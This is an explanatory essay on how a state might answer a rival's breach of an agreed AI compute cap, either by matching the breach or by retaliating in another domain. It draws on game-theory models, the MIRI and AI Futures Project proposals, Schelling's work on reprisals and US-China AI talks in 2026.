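# In-kind and cross-domain retaliation for breaches of AI development limits

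## AI development limits, breaches and the two kinds of reply

An AI development limit is an agreed ceiling or pause on building more capable AI systems. In recent proposals it is usually a cap on compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI. The cap limits how much computation a developer may use to train one model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single steps of arithmetic. Training a large model takes trillions of trillions of FLOPs.

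Compute is convenient to limit because it is bulky. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts the hardware for training a leading model at 10,000 or even 100,000 specialised chips. Under the regime Barnett describes, states move every large cluster of AI chips into monitored data centres, track newly made chips so that they go nowhere else, and restrict research that would let developers get the same results with less hardware. The research restrictions are important because better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given level of ability. Estimates of the reduction range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year, so a fixed cap soon stops limiting much.

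Suppose two rival states, A and B, have agreed to cap each training run at 10²⁴ FLOP, and A later discovers that B has trained a model with ten times that amount. This is a breach, an act that breaks the agreed limit, whether B acted openly or in secret. Even if B deleted every copy of the model, it could hardly prove this to A, because a model is software, as Barnett points out, and the best openly downloadable ones are about a terabyte in size. A's reply cannot restore the situation before the breach, but it can change what B does next or how much B gains from the model.

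### What A can do

A could protest and do nothing more. If it wants to penalize B for the breach, it can retaliate in kind or in another domain.

In-kind retaliation means that A complies less strictly with the same limit. A might take a matched step, which is a reply of the same size and type as the breach, such as training one model with 10²⁵ FLOP and then going back under the cap. Or A might choose a restart, which means dropping the cap and resuming unrestricted development.

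Cross-domain retaliation means A responds to B's breach with a different type of measure. It could raise tariffs, freeze the assets of B's companies, break off talks, suspend its part in an arms treaty or disable B's data centres. A can do any of this while keeping its own training under the cap.

Some replies are hard to classify. Suppose A responds to B's breach by ending sales of AI chips to B. B will probably see the connection at once, because the agreement caps the compute that those chips provide. But A is reducing B's access to compute rather than exceeding the cap itself, as B did. An in-kind reply would add a second oversized model to the one B trained, while an export ban adds none. Export controls are therefore cross-domain retaliation, although they are much more closely related to the breach than a tariff on steel would be.

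A might also leave the agreement lawfully. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends that such a treaty allow withdrawal in extraordinary circumstances at four months' notice, about the time that the fastest builders have needed to put up a frontier data centre. Finke had another danger in mind, a state outside the treaty catching up with its members. For A, four months is a long wait when B already has its model, and withdrawal ends A's duties altogether. (Treaty law also gives a wronged party grounds to suspend its obligations after a serious breach.)

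### Why the agreement rests on the parties' own replies

A and B are in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by breaking the agreement, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if both had kept it. As an illustration, suppose a year of mutual restraint is worth 3 to each state and a year in which both race is worth 1. A state that races alone gets 5, and the other gets 0. If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back too and 5 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. A does better by racing in both cases, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 1 when they could have had 3.

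Two firms in the same country could sign a contract and rely on a court to enforce it, but no court can force a great power to switch off a data centre. The prospect of future payoffs can hold the agreement together instead. Suppose A keeps to the cap for as long as B does and races for ever after a single breach. B then gets 3 every year if it complies, or 5 in the year it breaches and 1 in every year after that. If δ is the weight B gives to next year's payoff relative to this year's, compliance is worth 3/(1 − δ) in total and a breach is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). B therefore does at least as well by complying whenever δ is at least one half.

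By the same sums, a cross-domain penalty that reduces B's payoff by more than 2 in the year of the breach would cancel the gain from racing alone, and A could leave its own cap in place. But B must believe that A will impose the penalty even if it hurts A as well.

The calculation rests on assumptions that are harder to meet with AI. A has to notice the breach soon, and B has to care about what happens the next year. If one secret training run could give B a decisive lead, B has little reason to fear what A does afterwards, and δ drops towards zero. The payoffs may also differ. A state convinced that an oversized model might kill its own citizens would not value racing alone at 5. It might prefer restraint as long as it could be sure of its rival, and it would then mainly need verification. Barnett makes the related point that a state that slows down alone risks falling behind, so lasting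 restraint requires checks on both sides.

In this model, A keeps B compliant by threatening to end the agreement. The threat is also awkward, because carrying it out would put both states back at 1.

Two tests therefore apply to any reply A might choose. The first is whether it limits escalation, meaning a rise in the dispute's intensity or its spread to new subjects. The second is whether it preserves the original restraint, with both states still training under the cap afterwards. A reply can do well on one test and badly on the other. If A restarted its programme, the cap would be gone even if no one made threats or imposed sanctions. If A imposed tariffs instead, it might stay under the cap, but the dispute would spread to trade. Any cross-domain reply takes the dispute into at least one new subject, so the main question for such replies is whether B retaliates there and the exchange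 continues.

### Where "cross-domain" comes from

The vocabulary of cross-domain retaliation comes from American defence planning. Lindsay and Gartzke (2016), in *Cybersecurity and Cross-Domain Deterrence*, define cross-domain deterrence as the use of threats of one type to discourage behaviour of another type, such as threatening economic sanctions in response to a cyberattack. Retaliation follows when the threat fails to prevent the act. The practice dates back at least to ancient Greece, when Sparta tried to deter Athens with its army and Athens tried to deter Sparta with its navy.

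US officials had little need for the term "cross-domain deterrence" until the late 2000s, when they grew worried about attacks on the satellites and computer networks their forces depended on. Russian cyberattacks had hit Estonia in 2007 and Georgia in 2008, and a Chinese anti-satellite test in 2007 had left a large cloud of debris in low orbit. Lindsay and Gartzke trace the term to US Strategic Command at about the time the Obama administration took office. In 2010 the Pentagon convened a working group, the Cross-Domain Deterrence Initiative, and gave scholars and industry experts classified briefings.

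One worry from those discussions also applies to A and B. New capabilities have no record of use, and rivals share no norms about how to respond to them proportionately, so a step that one side means as calming could provoke the other to strike first. An oversized training run has no customary response either. Lindsay and Gartzke warn that a challenger deterred in one respect has a reason to look for a way around the barrier, though they do not conclude that complexity makes deterrence fail. Under a compute cap, B might split a large run across many small clusters that the rules permit, a technique that Barnett lists among the threats to such caps.

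### The position in December 2026

A and B have no real counterparts yet. Any serious limit on AI development would have to include the United States and China, and as of December 2026 no binding limit exists between them.

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to open a dialogue on AI between their governments. The last official talks had been in May 2024, and Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, called the gap remarkable given the pace of the technology. At a summit in Washington in September, the two sides set the next round for November and agreed on a communication channel for AI incidents, as Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) confirmed from the Chinese side. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, says it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each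 government would have to tell the other. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.) The leaders did not reach a formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*. They also extended a trade truce by two months and planned a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

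Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this will work, as Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The understanding concerns the use of AI in war and does not limit what either state may build.

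Earlier that same week, the US Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. There was no limit on AI development at the time, so the restrictions were not a response to a breach. If there had been one, Beijing might have found it hard to tell whether the restrictions were a punishment or ordinary competition.

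Nobody has observed a state respond to a breach of an AI development limit, so the evidence on how A and B would behave comes from models, proposals and other fields, especially nuclear arms control.

### Two proposals for a limit

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation whose staff think that AI far beyond human ability could cause human extinction, published a draft treaty in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. The cap is strict enough to rule out training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model already in use by then, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Outside monitored facilities, nobody could keep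 a cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

An Executive Council of the United States and China would govern the agreement, which would be enforced through export controls, sanctions and, if needed, disruption of forbidden projects. Scher and colleagues want both countries to join from the start because, if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in only about six months. They concede that the political will for such a treaty does not exist.

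Their draft also restricts research into better algorithms, which complicates the example of A and B. A can match the size of an oversized training run, but it is much less obvious what response would be equal to a piece of forbidden research.

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit best known for the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, published Plan A in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the plan's scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, AI that far surpasses humans, from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* describes the core as a "verified slowdown" in which companies in several countries advance slowly and in view of one another. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the plan starts with each country declaring its compute and the whole world temporarily pausing new training runs. Each country would then regulate its own companies while the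 others checked. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* puts about 99% of the relevant compute in large data centres that states could declare. If the deal broke down, the compute built since its start would be destroyed.

The two plans differ on how long to stop. MIRI's halt could last for decades. Plan A predicts that a complete and permanent pause would almost certainly collapse within years or decades, and that the risk of somebody building superintelligence in secret would grow the longer it lasted. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* raises an objection about what would happen if Plan A itself broke down. Plan A holds back software from about 2030 while total compute grows roughly 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040, so a state that restarted development in 2040 would do so in a world with some 10,000 times the compute of 2030. The objection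 has force, and it explains why Plan A depends so heavily on destroying the new hardware in time.

Finke finds two assumptions in the literature about what would follow a breach of an AI agreement. Some writers suppose that the agreement would work like most other treaties, so a violation might lead to sanctions or go to the United Nations Security Council. The United States and China can each veto Council action, so it would be of little use against either. Other writers suppose that the parties would jointly hold the keys to one another's AI hardware, so any party could halt the others by withholding its key. Finke hopes for such hardware but does not count on it. Without it, the great powers would be "bound by only minor material factors", and they would comply mainly to protect their reputations. How much reputation would matter depends on whether states with advanced AI continue to gain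 from trade with states that lack it, which Finke considers uncertain. Under both assumptions, A does not respond to B's breach by relaxing its own restraint, although the repeated game depends on that response.

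## Relaxing one's own limit: what it recovers and what it risks

A's threat to race after a breach restrains B only if B believes A would carry it out. Once B has breached, racing has to be worth more to A than staying under the cap alone. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this choice for a pause between a leading AI power (A) and a follower six months behind it (B).

Both states in Gan's game have stopped making their AI more capable, and either can secretly start again. If A discovers a breach in time, it can wait or it can restart its own programme. The game has no smaller in-kind reply. Each state values survival and control over the most advanced AI, and each pays for what it develops. Gan's baseline numbers give A these payoffs:

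| Outcome | Calculation | Payoff to A |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation: both hold back | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Unanswered breakout: A advances, B holds back | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Contested race: both advance | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Waiting: A holds back, B advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

The first number in each calculation is the chance of avoiding a catastrophe, such as a loss of control over AI. The risk is 10% if neither state advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Survival is worth 1 and full control another 4. If both states advance or neither does, each expects half the control, worth 2. Developing subtracts 0.8 from a state's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2. B's payoffs mirror A's. All the inputs are illustrative, and Gan had no evidence on which to base the values of survival and control.

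### When a restart is believable

Suppose A discovers B's breach in time. Waiting gives A 0.6 and racing gives it 1.0, so A restarts. To see what drives the choice, let p₁ be the probability of catastrophe when one state races and p₂ the probability when both do. Y is the value of survival apart from control, Z is the value of full control, and s is the share of control that A expects from a contested race. Development costs c and pausing costs d. Waiting is then worth (1 − p₁)Y − d to A, and racing is worth (1 − p₂)(Y + sZ) − c. A prefers to race when

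(1 − p₂)sZ > (c − d) + (p₂ − p₁)Y.

The left side is the control that A regains, weighted by the chance of surviving to use it. The right side is the extra cost of development plus the extra risk to everything else A values. At baseline the left side is 0.6 × 0.5 × 4 = 1.2 and the right side is 0.6 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.8, so the threat is credible. But carrying it out restores only part of A's strategic position and none of the restraint, which leaves A far below the 2.5 it had under the agreement.

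The threat holds only by a thin margin. If p₂ rises and the other inputs stay fixed, the left side shrinks and the right side grows until they are equal at about 53%. At 60%, racing is worth 0.4 to A and waiting is still worth 0.6. B can do the same calculation and go ahead without fearing a restart. The threat also fails if p₂ stays at 40% but Y reaches 3. A government with those values would gain nothing by restarting, even though it would still rate control over AI (4) above everything else it could lose (3).

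The more both states fear a race, the more they gain from an agreement that relies on in-kind retaliation, but the less believable their threat to retaliate by joining the race. When p₂ is 40%, mutual restraint is worth 1.5 more to each state than a race, and when p₂ is 60%, it is worth 2.1 more. Above 53%, the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a game of chicken, in which the state that moves first can expect the other to back down. Leaders who doubt the danger could threaten a restart more convincingly, but they would also have less reason to sign a limit.

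This problem also arises in Gan, with less forgiving inputs. In a simulation of rapid AI progress that accompanies the game, a race begun at the start of the pause ends in catastrophe 80% of the time. At that risk A would rather wait than race, so no amount of monitoring deters B. But both states continue safety research during the pause, which makes a later race more survivable, and A's threat to race becomes credible after 6.1 months. The agreement can then last until month 10.4. In a milder version of the simulation, where a race carries a 28% risk of catastrophe, A's threat is credible from the first day. But the states gain so little from cooperating that monitoring is not worth its cost beyond month 0.1, or beyond month 5.3 if the cost is halved.

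Barnett, by contrast, expects that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI development would probably be worried enough to enforce the limit on others. Both points can be true, because Barnett is considering measures that stop the violator, in extreme cases by force. Someone who is frightened of advanced AI has strong reasons to shut down B's programme and not to start a second one. The paradox is therefore a weakness of in-kind retaliation in particular, though whether sanctions avoid it depends on what they cost A.

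### How much danger A would add

Gan's simulation covers the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A leader at full speed takes 18 months to get through it. If both states first pause for 12 months and continue their safety research, the probability of catastrophe falls from 80% to 27%, and a 24-month pause lowers it to 7%. These figures come from an illustrative scenario and are not forecasts. The scenario's main inputs are judgements by the AI Futures Project, including a 75% chance of catastrophe for a leader that never slows down.

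In the simulation, the leader's own programme accounts for 67 of the 80 percentage points of risk, and the follower's accounts for 13. If the leader pauses alone for 12 months while the follower races, the total risk is 29%, hardly worse than when both pause. In this scenario, A would harm itself more by restarting at once than B had harmed it by breaching.

The result depends heavily on what happens after one country finishes. Gan assumes that the other then poses no further danger, perhaps because the winner steps in to stop it. If both programmes run to completion, a race carries a 99% risk and A's lone pause only reduces it to 94%, so A's restraint would achieve little unless something else stopped B.

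*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues, without relying on a simulation, that racing endangers the racer. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as capable as the best humans at every kind of mental work.) A state that builds AGI first might lose control of a system with the wrong goals. A small group could misuse a system that works as intended, or a rival that expects to be dominated could start a preventive war. Competition might also lead people to hand power to AI little by little, or a string of rapid disruptions might bring down institutions that could have coped with each one separately. Technical work on making AI follow its designers' intentions addresses only the first danger.

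Racing also reduces the time for that work. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long with each generation of AI before the next one replaces it. Tests for dangerous abilities are also much less useful if the state running them cannot risk stopping when the results are bad. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that if AI makes it easier to find submarines and warheads, governments may fear losing their nuclear weapons and feel pressed to strike early.

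They also consider the objection that if B is already racing, most of these dangers exist whatever A does, so A adds only a little risk by joining and greatly reduces the chance of B dominating it. Gan's condition can show how much this helps. If p₁ equals p₂, A's restart adds no risk, and its threat stays credible until the risk reaches 70%, compared with 53% before. The threat still fails above that level because control is worthless after a catastrophe, and A has to pay for development whether or not one occurs.

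Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not say whether a state should race if its rival is certain to race no matter what. They think such certainty is unrealistic, since a state's own conduct affects what its rival does. Yet in their payoff table, a state whose rival races gets 1 by racing too and 0 by holding back, which favours a restart. They warn that little about these numbers is meaningful beyond their ranking, and that human extinction could be far worse than a rival's dominance. A's choice therefore depends heavily on whether B's breach was the start of a race or a single oversized model.

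### Why a one-in-three chance of discovery can deter, and why it stops being enough

B can be deterred even if discovery is uncertain. If B breaches and A finds out in time, A restarts and B gets 1.0, which is 1.5 less than under the agreement. If A does not find out in time, B gets 3.2, a gain of 0.7. B breaks even when the chance of timely discovery is 0.7 / (0.7 + 1.5), or about 32%. At the start of Gan's pause, B needs 12 months to catch up with A. Monitoring that takes 31 months on average to expose a breach has a 32% chance of exposing it within those 12 months, which is enough to deter B.

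A may not find this reassuring, because a breach at that level of monitoring still succeeds 68% of the time. Better monitoring costs more, and neither state will spend more on it than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating. Under Gan's cost assumption, spending 1.5 gives about a 49% chance of timely discovery. The threat of a restart may deter a B that weighs its payoffs correctly while giving A little protection against a B that miscalculates.

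The time B needs to catch up is A's response window, less any time A needs to get its programme running again. The window begins at 12 months, although B is only six months behind, because about 81% of B's initial progress comes from ideas that spread from A. That source dries up as the gap closes. In the model, total compute goes on doubling every six months during the pause. A secret programme that B launches later therefore starts from the same ability with more compute, and it reaches A's frozen level sooner. A's visible lead has not changed, but A has less time to respond. Gan calculates the effect as follows:

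| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Value of the agreement after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.70 |

A race is worth 1.0 to each state. The agreement stops being worth its cost at month 18.9, and by month 24 both states would rather race than pay for monitoring good enough to deter a breach. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8. If the two states also commit to the same safety research and verify it, the agreement can last until month 25.5 with monitoring at its original cost.

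These dates assume that A can restart immediately. If it needs one month, the agreement lasts only until month 14.8, and if it needs two, until month 10.9. If A had to serve out Finke's four months' notice of withdrawal before restarting, the threat would stop deterring B in about the fourth month of the pause. A state that relies on in-kind retaliation has to keep its researchers and data centres ready to restart, which its rival could easily mistake for preparations for a breach.

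More evenly matched rivals have even less time. If B had as much compute as A but was still six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, more than either state would buy at the baseline price.

Gan's window also depends on the assumption that A loses something decisive as soon as B overtakes it, for example because B can use even a temporary lead. In the simulation, even if A waits out the full 36-month pause and B overtakes it, A still reaches the final stage first, in month 39.6. Once B can no longer draw on A's ideas, its research runs at only about 13% of A's pace. A leader with that large an advantage could leave a breach unanswered for quite some time, but it could wait much less if B can do serious harm with a temporary lead.

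### A restart after a long pause

The longer the pause lasts, the faster the race that A threatens to join would be. Forethought has estimated the speed-up if Plan A failed. The plan's designers reckon that each tenfold increase in compute would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI at an accelerating rate, about five times as fast. After the hundredfold growth in compute by 2033, an explosion would be about 25 times as fast as one without the plan, so what would have taken a year would take a couple of weeks. By 2040, it would be about 600 times as fast, and the same progress would take less than a day.

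Banned algorithms can accumulate as well as compute. Under Plan A, companies publish new algorithms and an international body decides which are too dangerous to use. A state that broke away could start using all the banned ones at once. If the race is over within days, A has to discover the breach almost immediately, and even if A is willing to restart, it may do so too late.

Gan's simulation gives a much more hopeful result for a similar build-up. Compute grows 64-fold over a 36-month pause, but the probability of catastrophe is only 2.3% if both states comply and resume development only after the pause ends. The results differ because Forethought treats a faster explosion as more dangerous in itself, while Gan assumes that each step up in capability carries a certain danger however quickly it is taken. In Gan's model, safety knowledge gained during the pause reduces that danger at every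 later step.

On Gan's view, A's threat to restart becomes more believable the longer the pause lasts, because a race becomes more survivable, whereas on Forethought's view it becomes less believable. Gan's assumption that safety knowledge keeps its value at every later level is generous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that it is often hard to tell whether findings from weaker systems carry over to stronger ones. Forethought acknowledges that its estimate has limits too. If an ordinary race were already 99% likely to kill everyone, a faster one could hardly add to the risk, so speed matters most to a state that had thought the race fairly safe.

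### Would A rather forgive?

Gan's game also leaves out a return to the pause. Once B has started to advance, it cannot stop, so A has to choose between payoffs of 0.6 and 1.0. An actual state in B's position might apologise, halt its programme and propose that both return to the cap. That could give A something close to 2.5 again, so A would be tempted to accept. But if B expects A to accept, B loses nothing when A discovers a breach and gains 0.7 when A does not, so deterrence fails however good the monitoring is.

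Economists who study environmental treaties know this problem well, since no court can enforce those treaties either. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, models a treaty as a repeated game that has to be renegotiation-proof, meaning that the parties must never all prefer to cancel a punishment once it is due. Permanent punishment fails this requirement because, after a breach, all the parties would do better by resuming cooperation, and all of them know this in advance.

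Barrett (1995), in *The economics of international agreements*, a report for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, sets two conditions for a punishment. It must leave the violator no better off than if it had complied, even if the violator resists as best it can. It must also leave the other parties at least as well off while they punish as they were under the agreement, so that they have no reason to call it off. Barrett is pessimistic mainly about treaties with many members, where only small punishments are believable. Two great powers are better placed to make larger punishments believable.

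A full restart is not a credible punishment, because the punisher would lose by carrying it out. In the simple example with yearly payoffs, A gets 3 a year under mutual restraint and 1 in a race, so it would always rather forgive. The penalty built into Plan A may have the same flaw. Forethought doubts, for instance, that China would carry out the agreed destruction of data centres after an American breach, since China would lose its own as well.

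The standard reply is that forgiving a breach is too risky for A. If A lets one pass, B may conclude that the next will also go unpunished, and B keeps whatever it learned from the first. In Gan's numbers, a race is bad for A, but waiting while B carries on is worse, and a return to 2.5 depends on B keeping its word. This is a strong argument against doing nothing but a weaker one for a full restart, because a smaller response might also show B that breaches have consequences.

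### A matched step compared with a full restart

Suppose B trains one oversized model and A discovers it. The next year A trains one of the same size while B keeps to the cap, and after that both comply again. In the yearly example, a state that exceeds the cap alone gets 5 and the other gets 0. A gets 5 in the year of its reply, more than the 3 it would get by forgiving. B gets 5 and then 0, instead of 3 and 3. B gains nothing by breaching if it values next year's payoff at least two thirds as much as this year's, whereas under the threat of permanent racing one half was enough. The milder penalty therefore requires a more patient B, but A has a reason to carry it out.

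B must also accept its bad year. If B races during A's turn, it gets 1 instead of 0 but only delays the penalty. B does better to take the penalty at once if it values next year's payoff at more than one third of this year's.

*Self-enforcing strategies to deter free-riding in the climate change mitigation game* (Heitzig, Lessmann and Zou, 2011) gives a general rule of this kind for countries that have promised to cut emissions. A country that falls short must cut more in the next period, and the others cut less, so the total stays the same. Because that total is already the best for the group, the countries can never all gain by cancelling the penalty. Applied to AI, the rule might give A and B a training allowance of 100 units each per year. If B uses 120, its allowance the next year might be 80 and A's 120, and if both comply, each returns to 100. The penalty grows with the breach, and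 an accidental overrun does not start a long series of reprisals.

Heitzig and colleagues prove that, under several assumptions, no country or group of countries gains by departing from the rule. They see an advantage in enforcing the cuts without trade sanctions, which are hard to push through against partners. They also admit that the few laboratory experiments on repeated games do not settle whether cooperation needs credible threats, since people sometimes cooperate without them.

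Some of the assumptions fit AI poorly. The rule requires every country's contribution to be public after each period, but A might discover only a third of B's breaches. Detection matters a great deal when the penalty is mild. In the yearly example, B gains 2 from a breach and loses 3 a year later from a matched step. Even if B cares about next year as much as this one, A has to discover at least two thirds of breaches for the penalty to deter. The threat of permanent racing can work with far less monitoring, as long as B believes it.

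Emissions also add up, so one country's extra cuts make up for another's shortfall. With AI, the danger may depend more on the most capable model than on total training. A's reply adds a second oversized model, and reducing B's allowance afterwards removes neither. If A has better algorithms, it may also get a more capable model than B's from the same computation. A matched step therefore limits the damage to the agreement only if A's model is no more capable than B's, so A has to match capability as well as FLOPs. If A fears such a model too much to value training one at 5, it would rather forgive B than take even a matched step.

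Gan's payoffs give a rough idea of when a matched step is better than a restart. A restart gives A 1.0. If A takes a matched step and then returns to the cap, it gets about 2.5 if B has stopped and 0.6 if B keeps racing, leaving aside the cost and risk of the extra model. The matched step therefore has the higher expected payoff unless A is at least 79% sure that B will keep racing. A does better still if it can watch B after the matched step and restart later if necessary. A may have time for this early in Gan's pause, when the window is 12 months. After two years the window is under six months, and A may have to choose before it knows whether B has stopped.

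## How a matching reply shows a limited aim

A matching reply only helps if B recognises it as one. A's oversized training run could also be the start of a return to racing, and if B expects that, it has good reason to keep racing itself. The case for a matching reply therefore depends on how easily B can tell from the action itself what A is responding to and where A will stop.

### Answering in the same currency

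States often choose a reply that resembles the offence, even when they have many other options. Thomas Schelling (1966), in *Arms and Influence*, calls this a tendency "to respond in the same language". If the Soviet Union restricted the travel of American diplomats, American officials first thought of restricting Soviet diplomats, not of retaliating over fisheries. When the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev complained about flights by American U-2 spy planes in 1960, he hinted that Soviet rockets might hit the bases in Pakistan and Norway that the planes used, although he could have threatened Pakistani ships or railways instead.

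Schelling's main example is from August 1964, when the United States bombed North Vietnamese torpedo boats and their bases after reports that the boats had attacked two American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin. In Schelling's view, equal damage to airfields would have looked less like a reply, and a week's delay would have weakened the connection to the reported attacks. If the bombing had continued day after day, it would have been hard to tell the reprisal from an attempt to exploit the situation.

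The habit of replying in kind may be partly laziness, since custom makes it easier to choose among the many ways to answer an enemy. But Schelling also sees good reasons for it. A reply that resembles the offence shows a willingness to accept limits and lets the opponent work out what will follow if it behaves well or badly. Such a reply can even support the broken rule by showing that somebody is still enforcing it.

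If A answers B's breach with a matching one, A also exceeds the cap, but B might still understand the step as enforcement of the cap. A tariff lacks this direct connection to the cap, but A would have other evidence to offer, because B's inspectors could see that A's own training was still under the cap.

Schelling separates replies meant to send a message from moves meant to avert defeat. China seems to have entered the Korean War mainly to stop American forces from conquering the whole peninsula, and no particular incident prompted its entry. When A restarts development, it is making the same type of move, because it is trying not to lose. A matched step is meant as a message, but A uses the same chips and engineers for both, so B has to infer the purpose from the size and timing of the run.

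The Tonkin case also shows that a reply can match the reported offence and still be a mistake. The second of the two reported attacks almost certainly never happened, and by the following spring American aircraft were bombing North Vietnam regularly. If A wrongly concluded that B had trained an oversized model and trained one in reply, A would be the first to breach the agreement.

### What a reprisal has to convey

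The problem came up again when American planners considered how to answer an attack on their satellites. Gurantz, in *Terrestrial Responses to Space Aggression* (2023), argues that a reprisal has to convey that it punishes a specific act, is limited, and will stop if the provocations stop. An opponent that sees the reprisal as unrelated or opportunistic may learn nothing about its own conduct, and may feel that it has to hit back or defend itself.

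Gurantz (2024), in *Symbolic Communication and Cross-Domain Deterrence*, concludes that in-kind retaliation is essentially symbolic. Its resemblance or relationship to the original attack identifies it as a reply, but it need not do equal harm or even use the same means.

In June 1993, for example, the United States fired missiles at the headquarters of Iraq's intelligence service in Baghdad after a failed plot to kill former President George H. W. Bush. Evidence implicated people the service had allegedly hired. Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called the building the "closest thing to the provocation". Gurantz thinks the strike probably did little to reduce Iraq's capacity for another plot. Strikes on other targets would have harmed Iraq as much, but their connection with the plot would have been less obvious.

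South Korea has followed the principle more literally. When North Korea launched eight missiles into the sea east of the peninsula in 2022, South Korea and the United States launched eight into the same waters. When North Korea flew drones across the border, South Korea sent its own drones north. Each response was clearly a reply to what the North had done. Gurantz does not examine whether North Korea then held back, so the cases are better evidence that an opponent can recognise a matching reply than that the reply calms the dispute.

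### Why A cannot simply explain itself

A could announce that a tariff, or an oversized training run, was a limited punishment for B's breach. Schelling gives several reasons why B might not believe it. Statements are easy to make, so they are weak evidence, especially from an adversary. Different parts of a government often say different things, and a later statement can contradict an earlier one. An action usually requires some sacrifice and is harder to take back.

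An official explanation may do little to change how others interpret a military action. In February 2008 the United States shot down one of its own satellites, just over a year after China had destroyed an old satellite in a weapons test. American officials said that their satellite was out of control and dangerous, and that the operation had nothing to do with China. Russia, China and many independent experts doubted this and saw the shootdown as a response to the Chinese test. Gurantz infers that a state also could not make two acts seem connected just by saying that they were. If the United States bombed a railway bridge after losing a satellite and called it retaliation, the other side would probably suspect that it had wanted to bomb the bridge anyway.

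The inference is plausible, but a single case is weak support for it, and Gurantz gives an example that points the other way. In 1996 Iraq attacked Kurdish forces in the north. American allies would not let the United States use their bases for a response there, so it struck air defences in the south. The speed of the response helped link it to the attack, as did the American habit of punishing Iraq with limited air strikes. France still objected that the targets had nothing to do with the provocation. Retaliation against an unrelated target can therefore work, but the state has to show the connection in some other way and may have to defend its choice of target even to its friends.

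### How B would read a training run

A training run is a poorer signal than a drone flight because it takes place inside a data centre that may also serve ordinary customers. If A does not announce the run and B's spies discover it, B will probably take it for a secret breach. A therefore has to announce the run before it begins, publish the evidence of B's breach and let B's inspectors in.

The size of a reply is also hard to see. Suppose B has trained a model with 10²⁵ FLOP and A wants to match it. One H100 chip does very roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so 10,000 of them would need about a month. If A ran them for three months, it would use three times as much computation as B did, and the building would look the same from outside.

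Limits of degree generally have this weakness. Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026) reprints Schelling's observation that both sides in the Second World War could understand "no gas" without discussion, while "some gas" would have raised endless questions about how much and where. "No training above 10²⁴ FLOP" is a fairly simple rule, but once A has exceeded it, neither 10²⁵ nor 3 × 10²⁵ is an obvious place to stop. The best available ceiling is the size of B's own run, because both sides already know that number. A should declare this ceiling in advance and use chips that B's inspectors can count and time. Multiplying the number of chips by their top speed and the hours they ran gives the most computation A could have done.

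A's motive is a harder problem. The missiles that hit the Iraqi headquarters brought the United States little military advantage, but A would gain a more capable model from a matched step. Its companies may have wanted one all along, and some of its officials may have opposed the cap from the start. The gain makes A's threat credible, but it also gives B reason to suspect that A was waiting for an excuse.

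A could reduce the suspicion by giving up part of the gain, for instance by keeping the new model in a monitored facility and not using it for AI research. But a restricted model also penalises B less, and if A gave up too much, it would rather forgive the breach than retaliate. At most, A can make its training run exactly as useful to itself as B's was to B, which requires B to reveal what its model can do.

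B also needs to know when A will stop, because a military build-up can outlast the reason for it. In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States expanded its own missile and bomber programmes. The "missile gap" turned out not to exist, but Schelling notes that this discovery came nowhere near reversing the decisions that the supposed gap had prompted. An AI programme would also acquire staff, contracts and political supporters that outlast the reason for starting it. A's announcement should therefore give an end condition that B can check, such as the completion of one run, after which the chips return to permitted work. A condition such as "until confidence returns" would be inadequate, because A alone could decide when it had been met.

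Timing also complicates a matching reply. A needs to respond while the breach is recent, but it may discover the breach months late, and its own training run takes a month or more. A prompt announcement can link the run to the breach, even if the run comes later. But if A started training the next day, B would ask how long A had been preparing. A could avoid this by telling B about its standby plans when the agreement begins.

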